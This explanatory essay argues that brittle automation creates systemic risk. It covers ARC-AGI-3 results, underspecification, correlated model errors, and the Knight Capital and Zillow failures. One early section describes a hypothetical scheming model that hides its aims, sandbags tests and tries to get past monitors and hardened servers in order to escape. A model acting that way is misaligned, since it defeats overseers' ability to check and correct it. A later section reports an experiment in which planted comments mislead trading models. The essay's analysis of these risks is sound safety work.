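# Brittle automation as a source of catastrophe

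## Why a lack of adaptability can look like safety

Brittle automation works well in the conditions its makers expected and gets sharply worse, often without warning, outside them. It can be a large language model, the text-trained AI behind chatbots and coding agents, or something much simpler, such as a program that reorders stock when a shelf runs low, a pump controller, or the driving software that a fleet of cars shares. Such a system can do damage without having aims of its own, as when a stock program keeps ordering at last month's rate during a flood.

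Much of the writing on AI safety concerns agentic risk, the risk that a capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Brittle automation mainly raises systemic risk, the risk that a whole network, such as a market or a transport system, stops working. A lack of adaptability can reduce the first risk while increasing the second. An AI system that cannot improvise would be bad at conspiring, but for the same reason it may be unreliable in an emergency.

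### The argument for safety through incapacity

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to work out what to do in unfamiliar situations, from crystallized intelligence, the skills and knowledge a person already has. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and some writers on AI safety think most of the models' ability is crystallized. A model can match people on the SAT, the American college admission test, and still be mediocre at many kinds of work that a person with the same score could learn.

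If models adapt poorly to unfamiliar situations, that is good news about agentic risk. Suppose a model were scheming, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend and worked to hide them. It would face several layers of oversight. Developers regularly test what the model can do and search its internal computations for signs of deception. They can also have other AI systems, each specialized in one domain, monitor its work, and harden the computers it runs on so that it has few ways to escape even if it fools the monitors. To get past all of this, its deception would have to fit each layer and hold up when something unexpected happens. That takes good general reasoning, and a store of familiar patterns would not help much.

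Even sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to look less capable, requires a model to reason about who is testing it and why. A model that reasons at length leaves traces that an overseer can find. The exception would be a model that could do all of this reasoning in a single pass through its network, before writing anything.

Proponents of this argument hedge it. In 2026, one gave only about a 20% chance that slow progress in fluid intelligence would seriously delay AI relative to forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI timelines. The protection may also be temporary. Developers whose models need huge amounts of data for every new domain have a strong incentive to look for a design that learns from less. Safety methods that suit today's models might not work on the new design, and the change could be abrupt because the new design would start with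 all the data and computing power that companies had accumulated for the old one.

A system that cannot plan its way around its overseers also cannot plan its way around a closed port or an unprecedented price. While conditions stay familiar, this weakness does no harm and nobody notices it, so firms give the system more work, let go of the people who used to do that work, and cut the spare stock, time, money or capacity that would absorb a disruption. When conditions then change for everyone at once, systems that share a model or a rule make the same mistake in the same hour and pass their errors to the systems that use their output, and the few people left to take over have too much to do. Whether more adaptable AI would be safer on balance depends on how often things actually go wrong in this way.

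### Measuring adaptability

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) turned the psychologists' distinction into a definition for AI. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks relative to its built-in knowledge and experience, adjusted for how far the tasks lie from that experience. By this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that they could use for other things. A strong chess program may lack that ability, because the general ability involved may have been entirely its programmers'.

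Chollet also grades systems by how far they can generalize beyond what they already know. The lowest grade is no generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible board belongs here, because it never meets anything new and so never has to adapt. Local generalization, or robustness, means handling new instances of a known task, as when software trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts a photograph it has not seen. Broad generalization, or flexibility, means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. A household robot would show it by entering a stranger's kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside living things. An everyday example is a shopkeeper who turns the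 shop into a delivery business within a week because the street has closed.

For automation that does not learn, Chollet's grades matter less than his distinction between situations that are new only to the system and those that are also new to its developer. A stock-control program with fixed rules can handle its first Christmas rush because its programmer anticipated it. The programmer supplied that adaptability, so it does not extend to situations the programmer did not foresee.

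A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions for which developers built or trained a system and the conditions in which it now operates. For example, if the cat-and-dog software starts receiving images from a night-vision camera, its task stays the same but the images look different. A person could still identify most of the animals with some effort. The software may keep labeling the images with as much confidence as before and get many of them wrong.

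That drop is brittleness, and it often surprises even the developers. A common reason, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), is that a model can memorize peculiarities of its training examples instead of learning principles that carry over to new cases. Because test examples often closely resemble training examples, the model passes the test, and the problem appears only after deployment.

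### What AI could and could not do by late 2026

The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to test fluid intelligence with as little help from stored knowledge as possible. The test consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the strongest AI models scored below 1%.

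The score measures efficiency as well as success. The formula in *Schema* (2026) gives level number *l* a weight of *l*, so later and harder levels count for more. It then multiplies the credit for each level by (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15, where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI system took. The result for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore earns a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that completed every level with ten times as many actions would score only about 1% for the game. This penalty is harsh for a game but sensible for assessing automation, because a system controlling a vehicle in traffic or a chemical plant cannot make a hundred trial moves.

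Six months later, scores were much higher. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 3 September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November, and that Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, did better on the standard setup, with 81.2%. The claim that AI in general has hardly any fluid intelligence is therefore based on outdated scores.

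On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official setup. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, Faisal gives 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one. How well a system adapts thus depends heavily on the software around the model. A firm that connects an excellent model to its business with a poor memory system may get something much more brittle than the published score suggests.

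It is less clear how far success at these games carries over to other work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thought the advance was probably genuine, but said the key unknown was how robust the new ability was, and he expected many problems in open-ended tasks. He wrote on the day of the announcement, and sceptics had not had early access. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) drew on later reports from users. He says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Neither measured anything comparable to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Still, every game in that test has a definite way to win, unlike the work of a dispatcher when half the roads are under water.

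### What organizations actually run

The worry about brittle automation applies best to the systems organizations already use, and those are mostly not the strongest models. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard setup cost about $26,000, an average of several hundred dollars per game. Few businesses would pay that much for an AI system to work out how to handle a late delivery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol as the one for everyday work.

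DeepSeek V4 Flash is a cheaper model from a Chinese developer, and anyone can download it. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that it scored 61.4% at four cents a task on ARC-AGI-2, the older test made of still puzzles. The same listing has no score for ARC-AGI-3, so the model's ability to explore an unfamiliar environment is unknown.

For language models, the lag between what exists and what ordinary firms can afford may be short. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from two months earlier, on a general index of model ability. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 15% as much per task.

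Older software, such as a reordering rule or a pump controller, does not improve when a laboratory releases a new model. Its owners may keep it for years because it works and replacing it means testing everything connected to it. The driving software in vehicle fleets falls somewhere in between. It learns from data, yet robotaxis have stalled in large numbers when conditions in a city became unusual. Much of the automation that could fail in a crisis therefore ranks low on Chollet's scale, however capable the best models are.

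### Would a person have done better?

An accident involving an automated system shows a lack of adaptability only if a competent person with the same information and time would have done better. Otherwise, it shows a fault or excessive speed. Without this test, it is easy to blame almost any automated system for failing to adapt.

Suppose a temperature sensor sticks at 60 degrees and a boiler controller, reading 60, keeps heating until something bursts. The sensor was at fault, because neither a person nor a cleverer controller would have saved the boiler with only that reading. Or suppose two trading programs drive a price to zero in under a second. No person could have stepped in that quickly, so the speed is what needs fixing.

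Suppose orders for bottled water rise tenfold in one week, and a stock program responds by buying ten times the usual amount for the whole of next spring. A human buyer who had the same sales figures and until Friday to decide would have suspected a storm or a panic, so in this case the harm comes from the program's lack of adaptability.

It is hard to judge whether a person with the same information would have done better, because a real buyer would also have heard the weather forecast, which the program may never have received. It helps to ask the question twice, once about a person limited to the program's data and once about a person who knows what people in that job normally know. If only the better-informed person would have done better, the weakness lies in the inputs the designers gave the program, and a more adaptable program with the same inputs might have ordered just as badly.

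The comparison should be with an ordinary person who is busy and doesn't know how events will turn out. People misjudge new situations too, and nearly every machine looks brittle next to an ideal expert with hindsight. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this mistake by taking its human baseline from people playing each game for the first time. In a real accident, the comparison has to be made separately for each step, because the answer can change from one step to the next. For example, a broken part may start the trouble, and then a system that cannot detect any change may keep it going for hours.

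## How a single automated system fails when conditions change

An automated system can fail when conditions change even if no part of it breaks. It passes its tests because they come from the conditions it was built for, and it keeps applying the same rule after those conditions change. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents*, a Georgetown University policy brief, that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction in settings that differ systematically, even if subtly, from those they were designed for.

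### What a test score measures

Suppose a grocer uses a program to decide how many delivery vans to book. Over three calm years, the shop had between 900 and 1,100 visitors a day and about a tenth as many home-delivery orders. The program learned from the first two years to forecast orders as 10% of visitors. In a test on the third year's data, it missed by an average of only three orders a day. Then an epidemic keeps people at home, so visitors drop to 200 a day and delivery orders climb to 500. The program forecasts 20 orders and misses by 480, which is 160 times its average error in the test.

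The test data contained no epidemic days, so the test result would have been the same whether the epidemic brought 50 orders a day or 5,000. If a share *s* of cases is of a new kind, the average error is (1 − *s*) × *E*<sub>old</sub> + *s* × *E*<sub>new</sub>, where *E*<sub>old</sub> and *E*<sub>new</sub> are the average errors on familiar and new cases. Testing estimates only *E*<sub>old</sub>. If a tenth of next year's days are epidemic days, the grocer's average error will be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 480, or about 51 orders a day.

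A test score still puts some limit on the average error when only the mix of familiar conditions changes. If no kind of day becomes more than twice as common as it was in the test data, and visitors and orders are related as before, the average error can at most double. This limit no longer applies once a kind of day appears that was not in the test data.

The program's estimate of its uncertainty has the same weakness. If it calculates a margin of error from its past errors, it may forecast 20 orders, give or take 8, on the first day of the epidemic. The grocer will discover the mistake by evening, but a firm that buys houses to resell may wait months to learn whether it paid too much, and can buy thousands more in the meantime.

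### Models that pass the same test and then differ

Suppose the grocer had a second program, which forecast orders at 10% of visits to the shop's website. In the calm years, website visits rose and fell with visits to the shop, so both programs got the same test score. During the epidemic, website visits rose to 5,000 a day, and the second program correctly forecast 500 orders. The grocer could not have told from the test which program to choose.

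D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The researchers distinguished this from cases in which the training data favour a bad rule, such as a skin-cancer program that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so a model had to use it to get the best score. When training is underspecified, a model that learns a sound rule scores just as well, but nothing in the training process selects it.

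Their simplest demonstration used a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate, β, and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* is β × *D*. That share is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. In the researchers' simulation, equally good fits produced peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of *D* from which the fitting procedure started.

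They found the same problem in models used in practice. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. All the copies did badly on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, but the seed had more effect on their scores. The average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones.

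The researchers also trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When they compared two copies in detail, the probabilities the two gave were about equally trustworthy on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but one copy's were clearly less trustworthy on images from a fifth type. The quality of diagnosis at a clinic that bought a new camera could therefore depend on an arbitrary number used in training the program.

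These models were small by current standards. A larger image model in the same study did better, classifying 55.5% of the pixelated photographs correctly, but its copies still varied about twenty times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones. Today's leading models adapt far better, but the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that their performance still depends on the software around them. A buyer should therefore test the model and that software together, under the conditions in which they will run.

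Developers can reduce the problem with what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, which run candidate programs under deliberately altered conditions. The grocer could have tried both programs on an imaginary day with an empty shop and a busy website. Stress tests work best for changes that people can foresee, because someone has to think of the conditions to test.

### Stopping, asking for help and carrying on

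A system that meets a situation its rule does not cover can stop, ask a person for help, or carry on with a wrong answer. To stop or ask, it must detect that the situation is unfamiliar. One method is to run several copies of a model and watch for disagreement. In the ResNet-50 experiment, two copies gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary photographs on average, and to 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. An increase like that could trigger an alarm, but the method fails when all the copies make the same mistake.

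Stopping is usually harmless when the work can wait, as with a program that checks loan applications, but it is dangerous when people depend on the system to keep going, as with a ventilator or a car in fast traffic. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, a fleet of driverless taxis brakes whenever its software detects a face near the windscreen. When buses start carrying advertisements showing a singer's face, the taxis stop short beside them and cause thousands of collisions.

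An automated system's request for help is useless if the answer comes too late or if the request doesn't reach anyone who understands it. Each request also takes up someone's time, so relying on human help works only as long as few systems send requests at once.

When a system keeps acting wrongly, the damage is roughly the number of actions per minute, times the harm from each, times the minutes until somebody stops it. A fast system can do great damage before anyone looks, and a slow one can do as much if its output appears normal for months. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, software runs a power company's turbines hard through a five-week heat wave because prices are high and its rule doesn't account for wear. Dozens of turbines fail, causing blackouts.

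Carrying on is often the right response to an unusual input, since most are harmless and a program that stopped for all of them would be useless. Stopping makes sense when the chance of a wrong answer, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the harm from pausing. A brittle system can get this comparison badly wrong because it estimates that chance from data gathered when conditions were stable.

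### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept trading. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose. The new code was meant to replace the old function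 on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When trading began, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

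Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees noticed shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

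The Knight case supports automatic limits more strongly than it supports more adaptable software. The missed server was a human slip, unrelated to the software's adaptability. Power Peg did meet changed conditions, in the sense that the code around it had changed since it was written. A clerk who saw 212 orders coming in and millions going out would have known that something was wrong, but a simple automatic comparison of the two numbers would also have caught it, and the SEC criticized Knight for not having one. Speed made the failure worse, because no clerk could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second. Knight's staff could think flexibly and had 45 minutes, yet one of their attempted repairs increased the damage.

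### Zillow Offers, 2018–2021

The problems at Zillow, an American property website, took months to develop. In 2018 the company launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them for a small margin. This required it to forecast prices three to six months ahead. WRAL TechWire, quoting the company's letter to shareholders, reported that Zillow aimed to keep its profit or loss on homes within two percentage points of zero.

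Zillow's Zestimate is an automated estimate of a home's current value. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. These figures don't show how well Zillow could predict a price months later. Overestimates also matter more when a firm buys homes, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. If half of a firm's offers are 7% too high and half are 7% too low, the average error is zero, but if owners accept only the high offers, the firm overpays by 7% on every home it buys.

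In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made a profit of 5.76% on the homes it sold, far above its two-point limit, partly because prices had risen so fast. That summer, price growth slowed sharply. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, so it had committed to thousands of purchases before it could learn from resales that it was overpaying. Zillow Group wrote down its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to recover. In November it decided to close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

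The reductions in value came to $407.9 million for the year. They are a better measure of the pricing error than the $881.5 million pre-tax loss in the part of the company that included Zillow Offers, because that part had also lost $320.3 million in 2020.

Zillow blamed the market. It wrote in its shareholder letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that its forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than it had modeled as possible. Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing research firm Zonda, similarly said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that COVID had broken economists' models.

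Investors who sued Zillow blamed its managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that let most of the case go ahead, summarizes their allegations. They alleged that Zillow was missing its home-buying targets, so it started a program called Project Ketchup, which raised offers well above what the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts recommended. The investors put the average increase between late spring and August 2021 at 4 to 8 percentage points.

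Zillow gave a different reason for the changes. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to the Supreme Court says the company adjusted its pricing when home prices were rising rapidly, to avoid offering owners too little, and that the adjustments overshot when the market cooled. Its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) adds that the pricing models had improved, but not enough to make the business viable.

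No trial will decide between these accounts unless the settlement falls through. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. Later that month, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reported a settlement that still needed a judge's approval. A verdict might not have established why Zillow overpaid, because the lawsuit was about what the company had told investors.

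The two sides agree that Zillow adjusted its pricing to keep its offers from being too low, but they disagree about the motive and about how much of the loss the adjustments explain. If the investors' figures are right, the increases were two to four times the margin Zillow had allowed itself, and could have caused heavy losses even with good forecasts. But the model seems to have already failed to predict the boom, because Zillow made an unexpectedly large profit on the homes it sold in the second quarter, most of which it probably bought before the alleged increases began. The most plausible reading is that the model first forecast prices too low, and that people then corrected it in a way that suited only a rising market.

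Zillow's managers had months to act, so speed was not the obstacle. A person with only the model's data might not have predicted the slowdown any better, and the managers, who knew much more, still overpaid. But they could have avoided most of the loss without predicting prices, by noticing that the forecasts had become unreliable and buying fewer homes until they improved. Zillow had done something similar in the first half of 2020, when it paused buying because of the pandemic, but in 2021 it kept buying until October.

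## Why many systems fail on the same case

Suppose a thousand firms each use an automated system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and more than 25 fail on the same day less than once a century. If all the failures share one cause, no system fails on 99 days out of 100 on average, and all thousand fail on the other. The average is ten failures a day in both cases. Competitors, repair crews and spare stock can make up for the loss of ten firms, but perhaps not of a thousand.

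Systems fail together when a trigger reaches many of them at once and they respond to it in the same way. A firm whose system fails one day in a hundred cannot tell from its own records whether other firms' systems fail on the same days. Knowing what software the firms run is not enough to tell either. A thousand pumps with the same controller will fail on different days if the trigger is a worn valve, since valves wear out at different times. But if a thousand grocers each write their own forecasting program, the programs may all fail on the first day of an epidemic if they were all trained on data from calm years.

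### How errors add up

Suppose *N* shops each forecast demand with their own program. Each program's error averages zero and has variance σ², the average squared error. The correlation between any two programs' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

To find the variance of the shops' average error, add the *N* errors, square the sum, take its average value and divide by *N*². Squaring the sum gives *N* terms that multiply an error by itself, each worth σ² on average. It also gives *N*(*N* − 1) terms that multiply the errors of two different shops, each worth ρσ² on average. The variance of the average error is therefore

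[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks toward zero as more shops join, because some programs forecast too high where others forecast too low. The second term stays the same size as *N* grows, because the number of pairs of shops grows about as fast as the *N*² in the denominator. This second term is the variance of the error the programs share, which averaging does not reduce.

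If a typical forecast is off by 10%, the average of a hundred independent forecasts is typically off by only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about 5.1%, and using a million forecasts would only reduce that to 5%. In general, averaging *N* forecasts with correlation ρ is as accurate as averaging *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. That number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25, any number of programs is equivalent to at most four independent ones.

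The formula also works for failures if each firm counts as 1 on a day when it fails and 0 otherwise. For the thousand firms, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about 3 if they fail independently and about 100 if they share a single cause. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from about 3 to 32.

The correlation alone is not enough to determine how bad the worst day is. A correlation of about 0.1 could mean that a random hundred firms fail on every tenth day, or that firms fail independently except on one day in a thousand, when all of them fail. In the second case, the industry has about a one-in-three chance of going three years without such a day, and its records would then show a correlation near zero. A grocer's test score from calm years can leave out the rare bad day in the same way.

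### Backups that share a weakness

Engineers often protect a system with backups, and they commonly calculate its reliability by assuming that the backups fail independently. If each of three backups fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they will fail together about once in a thousand times, a thousand times as often as the engineers expected.

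If each backup fails with probability *p*, and a share β of its failures is common to all *k* backups, the chance of losing all of them is roughly β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]<sup>*k*</sup>. With the numbers above, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than 0.000001. A fourth backup shrinks only the second term, so it barely reduces the total risk. To reduce it substantially, the designer would have to make the common cause rarer.

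Identical software is an obvious cause of shared failures, because copying a program also copies any dormant fault in it. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) makes this point, citing the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two navigation units ran the same software, reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, and both units shut down on the same out-of-range number.

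Having different people write each backup program helps, but the programs can still fail on the same cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

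Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed a 200-case entrance test. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, and models from different companies made the same mistakes there.

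Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent.

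Programs can also share a weakness because they learned from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a rare group that makes up a share *q* of the population. The probability that a training sample of *n* people includes nobody from the group is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37% if *q* is 1% and *n* is 100. If many firms train on that one sample, all their models may fail on the group. Retraining with a new random seed can help when an error came from arbitrary choices in training, but not when the data contain no examples of the group. For a stock program or a pump controller, the missing group may be a kind of day, such as the first day of an epidemic. Every firm in a country can lack examples of it because it has not happened there yet.

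### How alike language models' mistakes are

Competing firms that buy AI from different suppliers might expect to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.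 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

After the researchers controlled for other differences, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. Counting suppliers may therefore overstate how varied a set of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues.

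Shared errors also weaken checks. When one model grades another's answers, it accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. A firm that uses one model to monitor another may miss the errors both models make.

However, these were exam questions, and some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models can choose the same plausible wrong option without sharing any particular flaw.

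Forecasts of real events look even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, taken from earlier research.

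That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. By that definition, two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither influenced the other. Part of the 0.77 must come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee.

Copies of one model should be more alike than models from different companies. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the copies traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy working alone.

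### How much agreement is too much

Two models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an even chance on the rest, independently of the other. Each model scores 75%. Multiplying their 25% error rates would suggest that both are wrong on 6.25% of the questions, but they are both wrong on 12.5%.

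Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier measurements partly reflect this effect. They reanalysed the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for agreement that these did not explain. On Helm, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models became slightly negative.

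This correction can also hide real similarity, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement among OpenAI's models when they analysed those models alone, but found some after adding other companies' models to the analysis. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the more varied Hugging Face data, some similarity remained after the correction. Those models formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers more closely than their subject strengths.

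The choice of baseline matters to a firm deciding whether to switch models. If two models fail together because of similar training, replacing one may help, but it won't if the case is hard for every model. The baseline matters much less for estimating how bad the worst day could be, where the right figure is the uncorrected rate of joint failure. If every pump in a town stops during an unprecedented storm, the town floods whether the controllers failed because they learned from the same data or because any controller would have failed.

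Leaderboard questions also test little of how models behave when conditions change. Models may then disagree more often, as D'Amour and colleagues' image-recognition models did. Systems that fail at the same time but in different ways do less harm than systems that fail in the same way if their errors can cancel out, as in a market, or if disagreement sets off an alarm. They do just as much harm if any wrong answer stops the work.

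### A simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied the effects of correlated behaviour in a market. They first measured the correlation by giving seven language models 64 trading situations, with varying prices, trends and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly it traded on the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If an asset worth $120 sells for $100, a trader who buys because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards $120. They set this part of the model's behaviour aside, which left its response to everything else, such as trends and opinions.

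These remaining responses were correlated, and the correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of a single model's remaining response was 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of that variance, leaving at least 0.010.

Seven models is a small sample. They form 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the trend. A higher correlation alone does not make a system riskier, because the variance that survives averaging is ρσ², and better models may make smaller errors. If σ² falls from 100 to 25 while ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the surviving variance falls from 20 to 15. It would increase only if ρ rose above 0.8. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities can change, but they tested only whether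 ρ rises with capability.

Their second experiment put models into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market used copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The models received a noisy estimate of the true value. The more random traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When only models traded, the average gap between the two was between 1.3 and 2.1, and it was smallest for the model that reacted most strongly to mispricing. Similar behaviour was an advantage here because the models were all acting on sound information.

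Ross and colleagues then showed every model eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the model to trade on a lower figure. With these comments, the price became less accurate as models replaced random traders. In markets with only models, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Between 42% and 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

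The experiment shows that the same similarity among traders can steady a market or destabilize it, depending on the information they receive. The size of the effect is a poor guide to real markets because each condition had only three runs and the misinformation was artificial. It was unanimous, repeated every round and accompanied by an instruction to act on it. The random traders were unaffected because they read nothing. The experiment included no human traders, who might also have followed the same estimate and eight comments. Real prices also depend on how trading programs react to one another, as in the flash crash of 2010.

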